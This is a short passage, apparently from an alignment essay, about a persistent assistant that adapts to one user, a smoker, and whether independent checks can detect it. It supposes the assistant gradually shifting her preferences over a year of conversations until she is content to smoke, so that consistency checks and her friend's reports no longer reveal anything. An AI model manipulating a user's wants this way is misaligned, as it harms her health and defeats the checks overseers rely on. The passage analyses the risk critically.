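*Constructive Alignment* argues that simpler methods may be adequate for systems with limited and passing influence, but that systems which persist and adapt to one person need stronger guarantees. The smoker's assistant is the second kind, so it can affect what she wants as well as what she says. Independent channels are good at catching an answer that she wouldn't give on another day or to another person, but they are much less useful once what she wants has changed. If a year of evening conversations with the assistant has left her content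 to smoke, she will say so at breakfast and write it in her diary, and her friend will truthfully report that she has changed her mind.
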